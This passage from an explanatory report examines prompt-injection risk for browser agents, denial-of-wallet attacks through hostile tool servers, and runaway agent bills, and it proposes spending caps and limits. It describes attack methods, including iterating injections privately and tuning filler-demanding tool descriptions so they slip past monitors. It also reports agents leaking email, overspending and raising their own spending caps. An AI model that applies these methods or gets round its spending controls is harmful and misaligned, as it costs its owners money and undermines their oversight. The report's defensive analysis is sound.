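Real attacks are not independent, as older test results show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rate of strong attacks on that model as 4.7 percent for one try, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. If each try had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rate would be 38 percent for ten tries, which is close to the reported figure, but more than 99 percent for 100, which is far too high.

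The likely reason is that attacks and situations differ. An average of 0.1 percent could mean that every attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance each time, or that one attack in a thousand always works and the rest never do. In the second case, varied attacks are more dangerous than repeated ones. An agent that meets the same useless attack 1,000 times is safe, but an agent that meets 1,000 attacks picked at random has a 63 percent chance of meeting one that works.

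Attempts can also stop being independent when an attacker learns from each failure, which makes the next attempt more likely to work. The person who wrote the hostile constitution did this with Ash in *Agents of Chaos*. It is fairly easy to do with browser agents, because anyone with a paid Claude subscription can install the extension and practise an attack on their own copy, where the target's owner will never see the failed attempts. Anthropic's point that real attackers do not know the system they are attacking is therefore stronger for a company's private agent than for a product with millions of users.

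N is the number of attacks, so harmless pages do not add to the risk. If an agent reads 200 pages a day and one page in 10,000 contains an injection, it encounters about seven attacks a year. If each attack has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 0.7 percent. At 2.64 percent per attack, it is about 18 percent. If one page in 100 contains an injection, the agent encounters 730 attacks a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 52 percent even at the 0.1 percent rate.

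These shares of hostile pages are invented, but the second is not absurd for an open forum. 10a Labs classed 1.48 percent of posts on Moltbook as malicious, although some were scams aimed at people. The sites an agent reads can affect its risk of being steered as much as the model it runs on.

An attack with a low success rate may still be worthwhile to an attacker who does not care which owner falls victim. Anthropic's card gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If a thousand agents read it and the success rate is 0.1 percent, the attacker can expect one success, even though each owner's risk from that email is tiny.

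With zero successes in 1,100 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 attacks would have a 93 percent chance of at least one success. The browser test is weaker evidence than 1,100 independent attempts because it made ten tries in each of 110 scenarios, and tries in the same scenario resemble one another. It also gives no upper limit on the success rate for kinds of attack that the testers did not think of.

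### The dispute over detectors and training

Willison argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a filter that stops 95 percent of attacks fails by the standards of web security. An attacker can keep trying until one attack gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study, supports his argument because it broke twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic warns in its card that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security. But in July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and saying he found this more exciting than its other test scores.

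Vendors mainly argue that several imperfect defences together can make an attack difficult. In auto mode, an attack has to get past both the probes and the program that reviews actions. If each stopped 95 percent of attacks independently, one in 400 would get past both. Failed attempts also give a vendor more chances to notice the attacker.

However, the two layers may not be independent. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier because it looked like an ordinary business request. An injection that makes a theft look like routine work could mislead both the program that reads the page and the program that checks the action.

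In Anthropic's test with the stronger coding attacker, the probes made each try much less likely to succeed but rarely stopped an attacker who could keep trying. They cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 percent, which raised the average number of tries needed from about two to about eight. With 200 tries available, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, the probes cut the rate from about 91 to 18 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

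Whether that is good enough depends on the attacker. A criminal who wants any thousand victims may give up on a product that takes eight times as much effort to attack as another, but someone who wants one particular finance director's mailbox will probably keep trying.

A safeguard against misuse by an agent's owner can also make the owner easier to attack. Anthropic filters requests that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and when a filter is triggered, an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the browser test, that model was Opus 4.8, which answered in 11 percent of attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful injections. These figures imply that an injection worked about one time in six on Opus 4.8, compared with less than one in a hundred on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

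The same numbers are also the best evidence that training helps. The stronger coding attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, without any probes. However, the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, which may have included the most effective injections. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, not on Fable 5.1. Even so, the model resisted every one of those attacks, so it has learned more than how to recognise a few well-known phrases.

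The most capable model for a browser agent is not necessarily the hardest to steer. Without safeguards, injection attempts in the browser succeeded 0.28 percent of the time against Sonnet 5, a smaller model, which was a lower rate than against either Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

For an owner, the disagreement between Willison and Anthropic comes down to whether a very low rate of successful attacks justifies giving an agent access to everything in a logged-in browser. Willison does not claim that detectors are useless, nor does Anthropic claim that they are complete. An owner who gives the agent a separate browser profile, logged in only to the accounts a task needs, can benefit from the better models without relying on them to protect the bank account.

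### Injection by criminals

There is still little evidence that criminals use these attacks successfully. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals are developing tools to inject prompts into AI agents. This suggests demand, since people rarely build tools for an attack they expect to fail, but it does not establish that anyone has lost data or money to these tools.

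EchoLeak and SalesBleed have no known victims, and the work on Claude for Chrome by Koi, LayerX and Manifold consists of demonstrations. The malicious posts on Moltbook are more direct evidence of attempted attacks, but they don't show that any succeeded.

Victims might not know they had been attacked. Malwarebytes warns that during an attack through a rogue extension, the user may see only a normal-looking Claude session or a brief request for permission. The mail service would record a visit by a properly logged-in user from their usual browser, and a bank investigating a payment would see much the same. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence against small thefts, although a campaign that emptied thousands of accounts would probably have been discovered.

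An owner's yearly risk depends as much on N, the number of attacks an agent meets in ordinary browsing, as on p, the chance that an attack succeeds. Vendors have measured p in thousands of trials, but there is no comparable measurement of N.

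## Beyond Max Tokens: a tool server that multiplies the user's bill

A tool server is an outside program that offers an agent functions to call, such as converting currencies or searching an archive. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. An agent's owner connects these servers on purpose, whereas a browser agent comes across hostile pages by chance. But whoever runs a tool server can also put text in front of the model, because they write every result and error message, as well as the description of each function, which enters the model's input before any call.

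In *Beyond Max Tokens* (January 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues used this text to run up costs. Their server led the agent through a chain of long, pointless calls before giving it the right answer. This is a denial-of-wallet attack, in which an attacker cheaply triggers work that someone else pays for. Zhang, Xia and colleagues write in *Persistent Billable State* (2026) that Kelly and colleagues first formally defined the term, for cloud services that charge by use.

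### What the hostile server changes

Suppose the owner asks how many yen 200 euros will buy. With an honest server, the model sends one short request, receives the result and answers. The hostile server offers a function with the same name and returns the same result, but only after the last of a series of steps. Its instructions require each request to include a step number and long filler text. After each valid request before the last, the server replies that the work is in progress and asks for the next step. If the model shortens the filler, the server returns an error and the model has to write it again.

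The model has to write the filler itself, and providers charge more for output than for input. eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

The attack doesn't require a software bug, and none of the server's messages contains a request that looks dangerous. To the model, the server resembles a real service with a tedious verification procedure.

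Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o turn ordinary tool descriptions into hostile ones, then improved the wording with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search treats each version of the text as a position and each small edit as a move. Another model made the edits, choosing from 16 kinds, and the team's software tested each new version on an agent. A version scored points if the agent completed the steps in order, and more if the agent also wrote the filler at full length. The search concentrated on promising versions but still tried some less-explored ones.

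Much of the attack's effect came from its handwritten wording. Without the search, the attack still produced about 33,000 to 71,000 output tokens per query. For the Qwen model on one benchmark, adding the search raised the success rate from 51.3 to 80.5 percent and the average output from 37,425 to 65,273 tokens.

### What the experiment measured

The team tested six models on two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. They kept only requests that needed one tool and one exchange with the user, and replaced live services with fixed placeholder answers. The table gives the average output tokens per query.

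| Model | ToolBench: normal | Attacked | Multiple | BFCL: normal | Attacked | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 195 | 77,052 | 395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 770 | 67,585 | 88 |
| GLM | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 389 | 67,656 | 174 |
| Mistral-Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 157 | 68,464 | 436 |
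| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |

The paper's best-known figure, a 658-fold increase in cost, is the highest of twelve results. The median is about 244 and the lowest is 66. The 658-fold increase came from Mistral-Large, and it is so high because the model's normal output was only 87 tokens. This was also the only case in which the attack produced fewer than 60,000 tokens.

The attack's success rate ranged from 76.3 to 96.2 percent. The models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence of how today's leading agents would fare.

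"Beyond Max Tokens" measures cost in output tokens, but a bill also includes input tokens. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and is billed at the Opus 5 prices. A normal query with one tool call and 87 output tokens costs about 5 cents, nearly all of it for input. An attack that spreads 57,255 output tokens over six tool calls costs about $2.60, including the cost of rereading the filler. The attack therefore multiplies the bill by about 50, although it multiplies output tokens by 658. An owner would need many such queries to lose a serious amount.

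The attack also slows other people's work when they share the hardware. Zhou and colleagues ran the models on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and the attack raised energy use by a factor of about 100 to 560. Peak use of the key-value cache, the memory that holds working data for the text in progress, rose from under 1 percent to between 35 and 74 percent. A harmless task running at the same time lost about half its speed on average. With Seed-32B on ToolBench, its speed fell from 4,001 to 1,417 tokens per second. This matters most to a company that hosts its own model, since a hostile tool used by one employee can delay everyone else.

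### Why long chains cost so much

At each step the model rereads everything so far. If the starting context is c tokens and each step adds d tokens, the first step reads c, the second reads c + d, and the last of n steps reads c + (n − 1)d. Adding these together gives the total input:

nc + dn(n − 1)/2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With c = 5,000 and d = 2,000, ten steps use 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 input tokens. A hundred steps use 500,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.4 million, 74 times as many. At $5 per million tokens, the input costs $0.70 for ten steps and $52 for a hundred.

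Caching and summarising are two common ways to reduce this cost. With caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. In October 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price to read cached text and 1.25 times the normal price to store new text for five minutes. With summarising, the program that calls the model replaces old material with a short summary. The last row of the table assumes a 2,000-token summary after every ten steps and includes the cost of writing the summaries.

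| | 10 steps | 100 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | $0.70 | $52.00 | 74 times |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $6.37 | 31 times |
| Summary every ten steps, no caching | $0.70 | About $9.60 | 14 times |

Caching makes a hundred steps much cheaper, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of steps. With summaries, doubling the length of a long task roughly doubles its cost. Using both loses some of the savings, because each new summary changes the cached text and the provider has to process it again. Caching also doesn't reduce the cost of output, which accounts for most of what Zhou's server adds to the bill.

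An agent that deletes old tool results may be unable to finish its task. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping, deleting and compressing these results with models from two providers. Keeping everything cost 21 to 36 percent more than the alternatives. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases after deletion, compared with 10 and 11 of 12 after compression.

The paper's most startling figure, an amplification of 14,293 times, is all the input in a session divided by the input of its first call. By the formula above, the hundred-step task would score 2,080 on this measure without any attack. The dollar figures are more informative. The median attacked session cost $0.72 and the most expensive $3.40, while no normal session cost more than $0.025. However, the normal sessions involved a different task. When the team compared attacked and normal sessions of four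 turns each, the attacked ones cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much. Padding the results added little on its own, and most of the extra cost came from making the agent take more turns.

### Smaller multiples in complete agents

Later studies attacked agents closer to the ones people use, and most found much smaller increases. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and colleagues (2026) put a similar procedure into an OpenClaw skill and ran it with three commercial models, paying real bills.

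| Model | Normal request | Under attack | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.081 to $0.286 | 4.2 to 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.021 to $0.023 | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $0.743 to $1.011 | 4.0 to 5.4 |

These costs use list prices without caching discounts, so the actual bills were probably lower. In the most expensive Claude run, the agent also failed to return the answer.

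Two things probably explain the gap between these results and Zhou's. First, a complete agent has a large input even for a simple request. OpenClaw's normal requests used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, so the attack started from a higher base. Second, the agents could run programs. The skill demanded long lists of numbers, and DeepSeek soon wrote a script to produce them instead of writing them out. Gemini did the same after first writing some of the numbers itself. Zhou's agents had one tool each and couldn't do this. Scripting reduced output but didn't end the attack, because the agents still had to go through the steps and reread the growing context.

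The mildest version of the attack added about 61 cents to a Claude request. If a heartbeat triggered the skill every half hour, that would add about $29 a day at list prices. Dong and colleagues switched off scheduled runs during their tests to protect their accounts.

Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SkillBloat*, rewrote coding agents' skills to call for needless checks and reports. Median token use rose four- to sixfold, and the largest increase was 76-fold. On one very simple task, the cost for GPT-5.5 rose from $0.21 to $5.41. These figures come from the most effective of about twenty attempts per task, so a typical attempt would have a smaller effect. In both pairs of models they compared, the stronger model wasted fewer tokens.

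*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and includes Claude Sonnet 5. The victim is a software company that charges customers a fixed subscription and pays for the agent's work itself. The attacker is a customer who supplies both a tool and a request. In one test, the customer asks the agent to create a chat channel and confirm that the staff directory has finished updating. The tool truthfully reports that updates are pending, and because new ones keep arriving, the agent keeps checking. One model made 200 tool calls instead of five and stopped only at the test's limit.

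Across five sets of business tasks, the average increase was about tenfold, and about fourfold for Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 also had the largest increase, making 94 times the normal number of requests on another benchmark. A capable model that takes seriously an instruction to confirm something may persist for longer. Yu and colleagues chose the tasks and simulated the endless updates, so these averages don't predict what a company would lose.

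### Why the right answer hides the attack

Most checks on an agent examine what it produces. The owner who asked about yen gets the correct amount, so the answer passes an accuracy test. No data leaves and no file changes, so a monitor for theft or damage finds nothing. Zhou and colleagues asked models to watch their own behaviour and ran two safety classifiers on the full record of each session. Both methods flagged fewer than 3 percent of these attacks, although they often caught an older attack that distracts a model with irrelevant puzzles. The filler in the newer attack looked like a required part of using the tool.

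An attentive owner might still notice the delay. One of the attacked Gemini runs in *Clawdrain* took 56 seconds longer than normal and made six more tool calls. A chat window may show those calls, but a terminal can replace them with a message that the agent is thinking, and the owner of a scheduled run may see nothing until they open the usage log.

Checking for repeated calls helps only against some attacks. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that records each tool call with its arguments and detects a loop within three identical repetitions. Zhou's server requires a new step number in each call, so no two successful calls match. The check would probably catch the repeated status requests in *OverServe*, but it could also interrupt an agent that is properly waiting for a slow job.

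### Limits that work

"Max tokens" commonly means the setting that limits the length of one model reply. Zhou's experiment set it at 16,384 tokens. An older attack confined to a single reply produced at most about 13,000 tokens. The hostile server stayed under the same limit on every call and reached its total by asking for about six calls. Lowering the limit would reduce the cost of each call, but the server could ask for more calls, and the owner's agent might be unable to write a long report. Zheng and Chen found that output limits reduced the waste but could also stop agents from completing their tasks.

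A limit has to cover the whole task. The owner can restrict the number of calls, the total tokens (input and output together) or the money spent. Zhou and colleagues found that limits on calls and tokens capped the worst-case cost, but the attack adapted and used up most of what the limits allowed. An owner should therefore set the limit at an amount they can afford to lose on every task.

Default limits are often too loose for this purpose. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) lists three agent frameworks that stop after 25 or 40 rounds or steps, which would allow Zhou's six calls. A separate limit for each tool would be tighter. A currency converter rarely needs more than two or three calls in a task, even if the whole agent needs hundreds.

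Zhang and colleagues tested a combination of four limits, on total tokens, sudden input growth, tool calls and spending, which the program around the model applied before each new model call. In replays of 41 recorded attacks, the combination stopped every attack at each of three levels of strictness. The check for sudden growth usually acted first, and it wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 normal sessions.

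The other limits disrupted legitimate tasks more. At the middle setting, the limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks of eight to twelve steps. In a separate test, a fixed limit of 10 cents stopped 9 of 24 tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of its ten stages. The owner would have paid for most of the work and received no result. The budget should therefore depend on the task, and the agent should save partial results before the budget runs out.

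Allowing only known tool servers prevents an agent from connecting to a stranger's server, but the owner has to decide which servers to trust. A listing in a public registry is weak evidence that a server is safe. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* reports that nine of eleven registries accepted a malicious test server without review. An approved server can also become unsafe if someone takes it over. They can change its results without changing its name, address or function descriptions, and an allowlist that checks only these would still let it through.

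The owner can't rely on the tool server to provide the limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public projects for MCP servers and connections and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. They reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software kit, who replied that the application running the agent is responsible for limiting what returns to the model. This division is sensible because only that application has information about the owner's task and budget, but it means the owner has to check the agent's own settings.

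### Cost attacks outside the laboratory

There appears to be no public case of a hostile tool server deliberately running up an owner's bill. Ordinary websites do contain cruder attempts to waste an AI system's resources. In April 2026 Google described a page designed to lure AI readers to a second page that sends endless text. Whoever made it probably wanted to keep automated readers away. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists hidden instructions to repeat a word thousands of times and rates them low in severity. Neither report identifies anyone who paid more as a result.

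The lack of cases may reflect a lack of motive. Someone who steals data can sell it, but the money from a denial-of-wallet attack goes to the model's provider. The attacker would need another reason, such as harming a competitor or using up a rival's quota. The operator of a tool server that charges for each call would have a more direct motive, since every needless call would bring in revenue.

Some attacks may also go unrecognised. An owner who investigates a surprising bill will find a long series of valid calls to a tool they installed, much like the record left by an agent stuck in an accidental loop.

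## Runaway bills and payments without a break-in

An accidental loop can cost far more than the hostile tools in those experiments did. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google-owned security company Mandiant, describes a financial company's accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 in charges in under an hour without being attacked. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells the case in detail.

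### One bad value in a ledger

The company, an unnamed global financial-services provider, used the agent to investigate mismatched entries in its ledger. The agent reached a record with a corrupted null value (a marker for an empty field), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt triggered more paid calls, which totaled more than 15,000. Because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, it also disrupted live transactions.

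The charges average about $3.30 per call. At $5 per million input tokens, that would buy about 660,000 tokens, so the calls either carried a very large amount of text or went to some other expensive service. The agent also made at least four calls a second, which is hard to do while waiting for each reply, so it was probably running many calls at once.

Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, thinks two controls were missing. One is a spending ceiling that the software checks before each paid call. The other is a rule that the agent stops and asks a person when a tool fails in a way the agent cannot resolve. A limit that stopped the agent at call 200 would have kept the loss to about $670.

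A tester could have caught the fault by giving the agent a broken record and watching what it did, which is how Jha and colleagues found drastic workarounds. Churchill's argument that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught it holds only for simulated attacks.

### Rented servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 an agent with the username JertLinc3522 asked the network's administrators for help joining. Lan Tian (2026) reproduces the message in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent said that its owner, JertLinc, wanted an index of the network, and that its instructions prevented it from writing code in project repositories. It had a deadline because its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire the following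 week.

The owner had restricted where the agent could write code and how long its key would last, but not how much it could spend. The agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about 24 hours. At that rate, the bill would have reached about $46,000 in a week.

*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When errors interrupted the set-up, the agent reran the same template, and each attempt added duplicate servers and load balancers, which spread traffic between servers.

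Cross mistakes the blogger Lan Tian for the agent's owner, so other details may also be wrong. Still, the arithmetic supports the explanation. Servers of that size list for a little over $2 an hour, so five would cost about $260 a day, or 4 percent of the bill. Most of the money must have gone on something else, such as the duplicates or data traffic.

Nobody broke into the owner's account, but Lan Tian describes how people on DN42 misled the agent, tried to waste its outgoing traffic (which AWS charges for), and set "tarpits" that trap AI readers in endless text. It is unclear how much this added to the bill, most of which Cross attributes to the repeated set-up.

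Cross also writes that the agent "resisted shutdown", but the only evidence is that it carried on when strangers with no authority over it tried to stop it. It stopped when its owner shut it down. An agent that obeyed every stranger would have other problems.

The word "bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title is probably a joke, since the post is in the blog's "Fun" category. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

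### A wallet that refilled itself

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, checked his phone at dinner and found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. He had set his prepaid account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Jenkins told the story in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*.

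Jenkins directed this work himself, partly from his phone, so it was less of a runaway than the other two cases. He blamed some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on his own habit of encouraging it until it had built something he did not want. He had no limit, although many of his employees had to ask for approval when they reached theirs.

He has since moved simple tasks to cheaper models and used a tool that makes the assistant answer in short, blunt sentences. He estimates this cuts token use by 70 percent. Short answers do little to reduce the cost of rereading files, so other users may save less.

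Larger companies have had the same problem. Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving access without usage caps, according to Lichtenberg. In a survey by WitnessAI, which sells software for controlling companies' use of AI, 68 percent of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year.

### Who bears the loss

| | Accounting agent | DN42 scanner | Coding sessions |
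|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A corrupted value and a failed tool | Errors while setting up servers | Long sessions that drifted off course |
| Missing limit | Calls and spending per task | Number and size of servers, total spending | Number of refills |
| How the owner noticed | Not reported | Charges about a day later, according to Cross | A look at the usage dashboard |
| Who paid | Presumably the company | The owner, who asked for donations | Jenkins or his company, with no refund |
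| Outside input | None reported | Yes, including attempts to waste traffic | None reported |

The account holder normally pays, even when the work was useless. JertLinc reportedly asked for a refund, arguing that the agent, not a person, had made the mistake. This argument is weak because AWS had supplied the servers, and the agent had ordered them with a valid key from its owner. To the provider, a pointless order can look the same as a sensible one.

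A better argument for sharing the loss is that the provider sees the usage before the customer does, earns money from the excess, and decides which limits to offer. AWS gave up some of that revenue when it cut JertLinc's bill by 71 percent, but an owner can't count on such a reduction. Jenkins complained that Claude has no button for a refund or a dispute.

A fixed subscription shifts the risk to the seller, as it did for the software company in the *OverServe* experiment. The seller then has a reason to set limits, so the customer's agent may stop sooner.

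### When an agent can pay people directly

In these cases the agents used services that charged their owners. An agent with a bank card or cryptocurrency wallet can also send money to someone, and recovering a payment is harder than negotiating a bill. No company can normally reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer, so the owner depends on the recipient to return the money.

Suppose the cycling assistant has a wallet for club fees and also answers posts on the forum. A member writes that their bike needs a repair they can't afford and asks for $5. The post contains no hidden command, and the member may be telling the truth, but the assistant has to decide whether its owner would want to give the money. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents handed over private email in response to similarly ordinary requests.

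The assistant could also send the wrong amount. Wallet software often counts in very small units, and a decimal point misplaced by three digits turns $5 into $5,000. A limit of $20 per payment would block this transfer whatever caused the mistake. The owner also needs a daily limit, because the assistant could make a hundred payments of $5. A list of approved recipients would protect the fees even better, since the assistant needs to pay only the club.

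These limits fail if the agent can change them. Jungco (2026) reports in *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* that researchers found agents could raise their own cryptocurrency spending caps with approval codes sent by email. An emailed code is meant to show that the account holder agrees, but if the agent can read the inbox, the code shows only that someone or something with access to it made the request. The owner should keep approval codes on a device the agent can't reach and use separate logins for changing limits and spending money.

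### What each limit does

Providers and agent programs offer several controls that sound alike, and some of them do not stop anything.

| Control | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Sends a message when recorded spending passes a threshold | The agent keeps spending |
| Hard cap | Refuses further paid use at a set amount | Useful work stops midway |
| Prepaid balance | Restricts use to money the owner has already paid in | The agent wastes the whole balance |
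| Automatic refill | Charges the owner's card when the balance runs low | The balance no longer limits the loss |
| Per-key budget | Caps everything charged through one access key | One bad task uses up the money for the others |
| Per-task budget | Caps one run of the agent | The agent starts many runs |
| Step limit | Ends a run after a set number of model or tool calls | A single call is very expensive |
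| Limit on parallel tasks | Caps how many runs happen at once | One run continues for days |

A per-task budget needs a monthly cap too. If a heartbeat starts a task every half hour and each task has a $1 budget, the agent can spend $1,440 in a 30-day month without exceeding any task's budget.

A separate key for each agent keeps one agent's mistakes from using up another's money. It also limits the damage if someone steals a key, because the thief can spend only what that key allows. In March 2026 Mandiant dealt with a series of attacks by a group that stole credentials for AI services, among other things.

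Step limits are simple to set. JumpCloud's *The Recursive Loop Trap in AI Agents* calls a hard limit on steps the most effective safeguard against loops, and also recommends a separate check for repeated calls. Either would probably have helped with the accounting agent. A step limit works less well for an agent that rents servers, because one call can order a machine that costs money every hour until someone deletes it, even if the agent has stopped. The DN42 owner needed a limit on the cloud account, such as a maximum number of servers.

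A token limit does not set a fixed limit on spending either. *The 272K Tripwire* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, warned in July that a session's bill could double at 272,000 tokens. It suggests a budget of 200,000 reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working out what to do. It also advises owners to choose a cheaper default model for sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts, because they may otherwise use its more expensive model. An agent that starts ten helpers on the expensive model can multiply its costs while taking few steps itself.

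### Why alerts come late

Spending alerts lag behind actual spending because providers need time to collect billing data. If an agent spends r dollars an hour and the alert arrives h hours after spending crosses the threshold, the owner loses another r × h dollars before hearing about it. The loss keeps growing until the owner responds.

AWS's guide to its budget service stated in 2025 that the service updated its information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. The next table uses a 12-hour delay and assumes that each agent spends at a steady rate until someone stops it.

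| | Spending per hour | Alert threshold | Time to reach it | Further spending before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook agent at $72 a month | $0.10 | $20 | About 8 days | $1.20 |
| DN42 scanner | $272 | $100 | 22 minutes | About $3,300 |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | $1,000 | 72 seconds | The whole remaining $49,000, since the run lasted under an hour |

An alert is good enough for the Moltbook agent. It might have saved the DN42 owner about half the bill. An alert would have been useless for the accounting agent because even a five-minute delay would have cost about $4,200.

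Runaway usage can continue after someone notices it. *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight* (2026) is a developer's account of running four agents that together used about 100 million input tokens on a heavy day. On the morning of Sunday 24 May 2026, the dashboard showed 262 million for a single day. By the next morning, the agents had used another 134 million.

The developer first asked how much this had cost. That couldn't be determined from the dashboard's token count alone, because the price per token depends on the model the agents were using. At 30 cents per million, 400 million input tokens would cost $120, and at $5 per million they would cost $2,000. The 5,080 requests averaged nearly 80,000 input tokens each but only about 600 output tokens, so the agents were mostly rereading.

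AWS also offers customers a tool that checks for problems after they occur. In *AWS Bill Shock Preventer*, Jamison (2026) calls surprise bills one of the most common pain points for startups and gives instructions for an agent that looks for idle machines and missing alerts. The agent can find a forgotten server before the end of the month, but it would catch a loop that lasts less than an hour only if it ran at the right moment.

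### Which provider limits stop spending

"Budget" can mean either an alert or a cap, depending on the provider. The terms below are those of three providers in 2025, and an owner should check the current ones before relying on them.

- **AWS:** A budget sent alerts by default. The customer could also have it stop particular servers or remove permissions automatically, but these actions relied on the same delayed data.
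- **Google Cloud:** A budget did not cap spending. The customer could connect its alerts to a program that switched off billing for a project, which stopped the paid services in it.
- **Anthropic:** Developers paid for use of the models in advance, and requests failed once the money ran out unless automatic refill was on. They could also set monthly spending limits for separate workspaces.

A model provider can enforce a spending cap more easily than a cloud provider can, because it handles each request as it arrives and can refuse the next one. A cloud provider also charges for stored data and running machines, even when nobody sends a request. To stop all charges, it would have to shut down the machines and delete the customer's data.

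For an agent with a prepaid model account, the simplest protection is to turn off automatic refill and keep the balance low. Without refills, Jenkins could have lost only what was already in the account. Smaller refills would not have helped much, since fifty charges of $20 also come to $1,000. His bank might have sent him more notifications, though. If the agent has to keep working, the owner can leave refills on and set a monthly maximum.

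### How to build a cap that holds

The owner, or whoever writes the agent's software, can also enforce a spending cap in the program that runs the agent. Before sending each model call, this program can calculate the call's highest possible cost by multiplying the input length and the maximum reply length by their respective prices and adding the results. If that amount would take spending over the cap, the program does not make the call.

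A careless version of this check can fail when tasks run in parallel. Suppose the cap is $10 and the agent has spent $9.50. If twenty tasks check the total at the same moment, a 40-cent call is within the cap for each of them. Together they spend $8, and the total reaches $17.50. To prevent this, the program has to reserve the money before each call. After it reserves 40 cents for the first task, only 10 cents remain, so it refuses the other nineteen. When a call costs less than its reservation, the program returns the difference to the budget.

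This works for model calls because their maximum cost is known. It works less well for a tool that sets its own price or a server that runs for an unknown length of time. For those, the program can require an end date and reserve the cost up to that date, or ask the owner to approve the purchase.

### The price of stopping

A hard cap can also stop useful work, as the 10-cent limit did in the test by Zhang and colleagues. But a higher cap allows a larger runaway bill.

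Suppose 95 of every 100 tasks cost about $2 and the other five need $6 to finish. With a $5 cap, those five stop unfinished, wasting $25. With a $10 cap, they all finish, but each runaway task can waste $5 more than before. The higher cap is cheaper on average unless more than five other tasks in every hundred run away. An owner who chooses it should still set a monthly limit, in case one fault affects every task.

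Stopping an agent partway through a task can do more harm than wasting money. If a cap halts an accounting agent after it has removed a payment from one customer's record but before it has added it to another's, the ledger is wrong. JumpCloud recommends that after a forced stop the software alert the user, log the error and return the system to a stable state. For a ledger, this means saving a group of changes only when all of them are complete. Churchill suggests that the agent only propose corrections, and that a person or a second check apply them, which would also have kept the loop away from live transactions.

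The program can also warn the agent when it has spent, say, 80 percent of the budget, so that it uses the remaining money to save its results and describe what is left to do. The model may not act on the warning, so the program still has to enforce the cap.

A spending cap creates a new weakness in an agent that answers strangers, because anyone who can make the agent spend can use up its budget and put it out of service. The people who tried to waste the DN42 agent's traffic might have stopped its scan this way. Giving each outsider a separate allowance makes this harder, as long as one person can't easily open many accounts.

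## Restricting a personal agent: OpenClaw as a worked example

A spending cap limits what an agent's mistakes cost, but not what the agent reads, reveals or sends. Suppose the cycling club member installs OpenClaw to follow the club's forum and a few public news feeds, and to handle mail. OpenClaw has settings for most of the restrictions the member needs, but several important ones are off by default.

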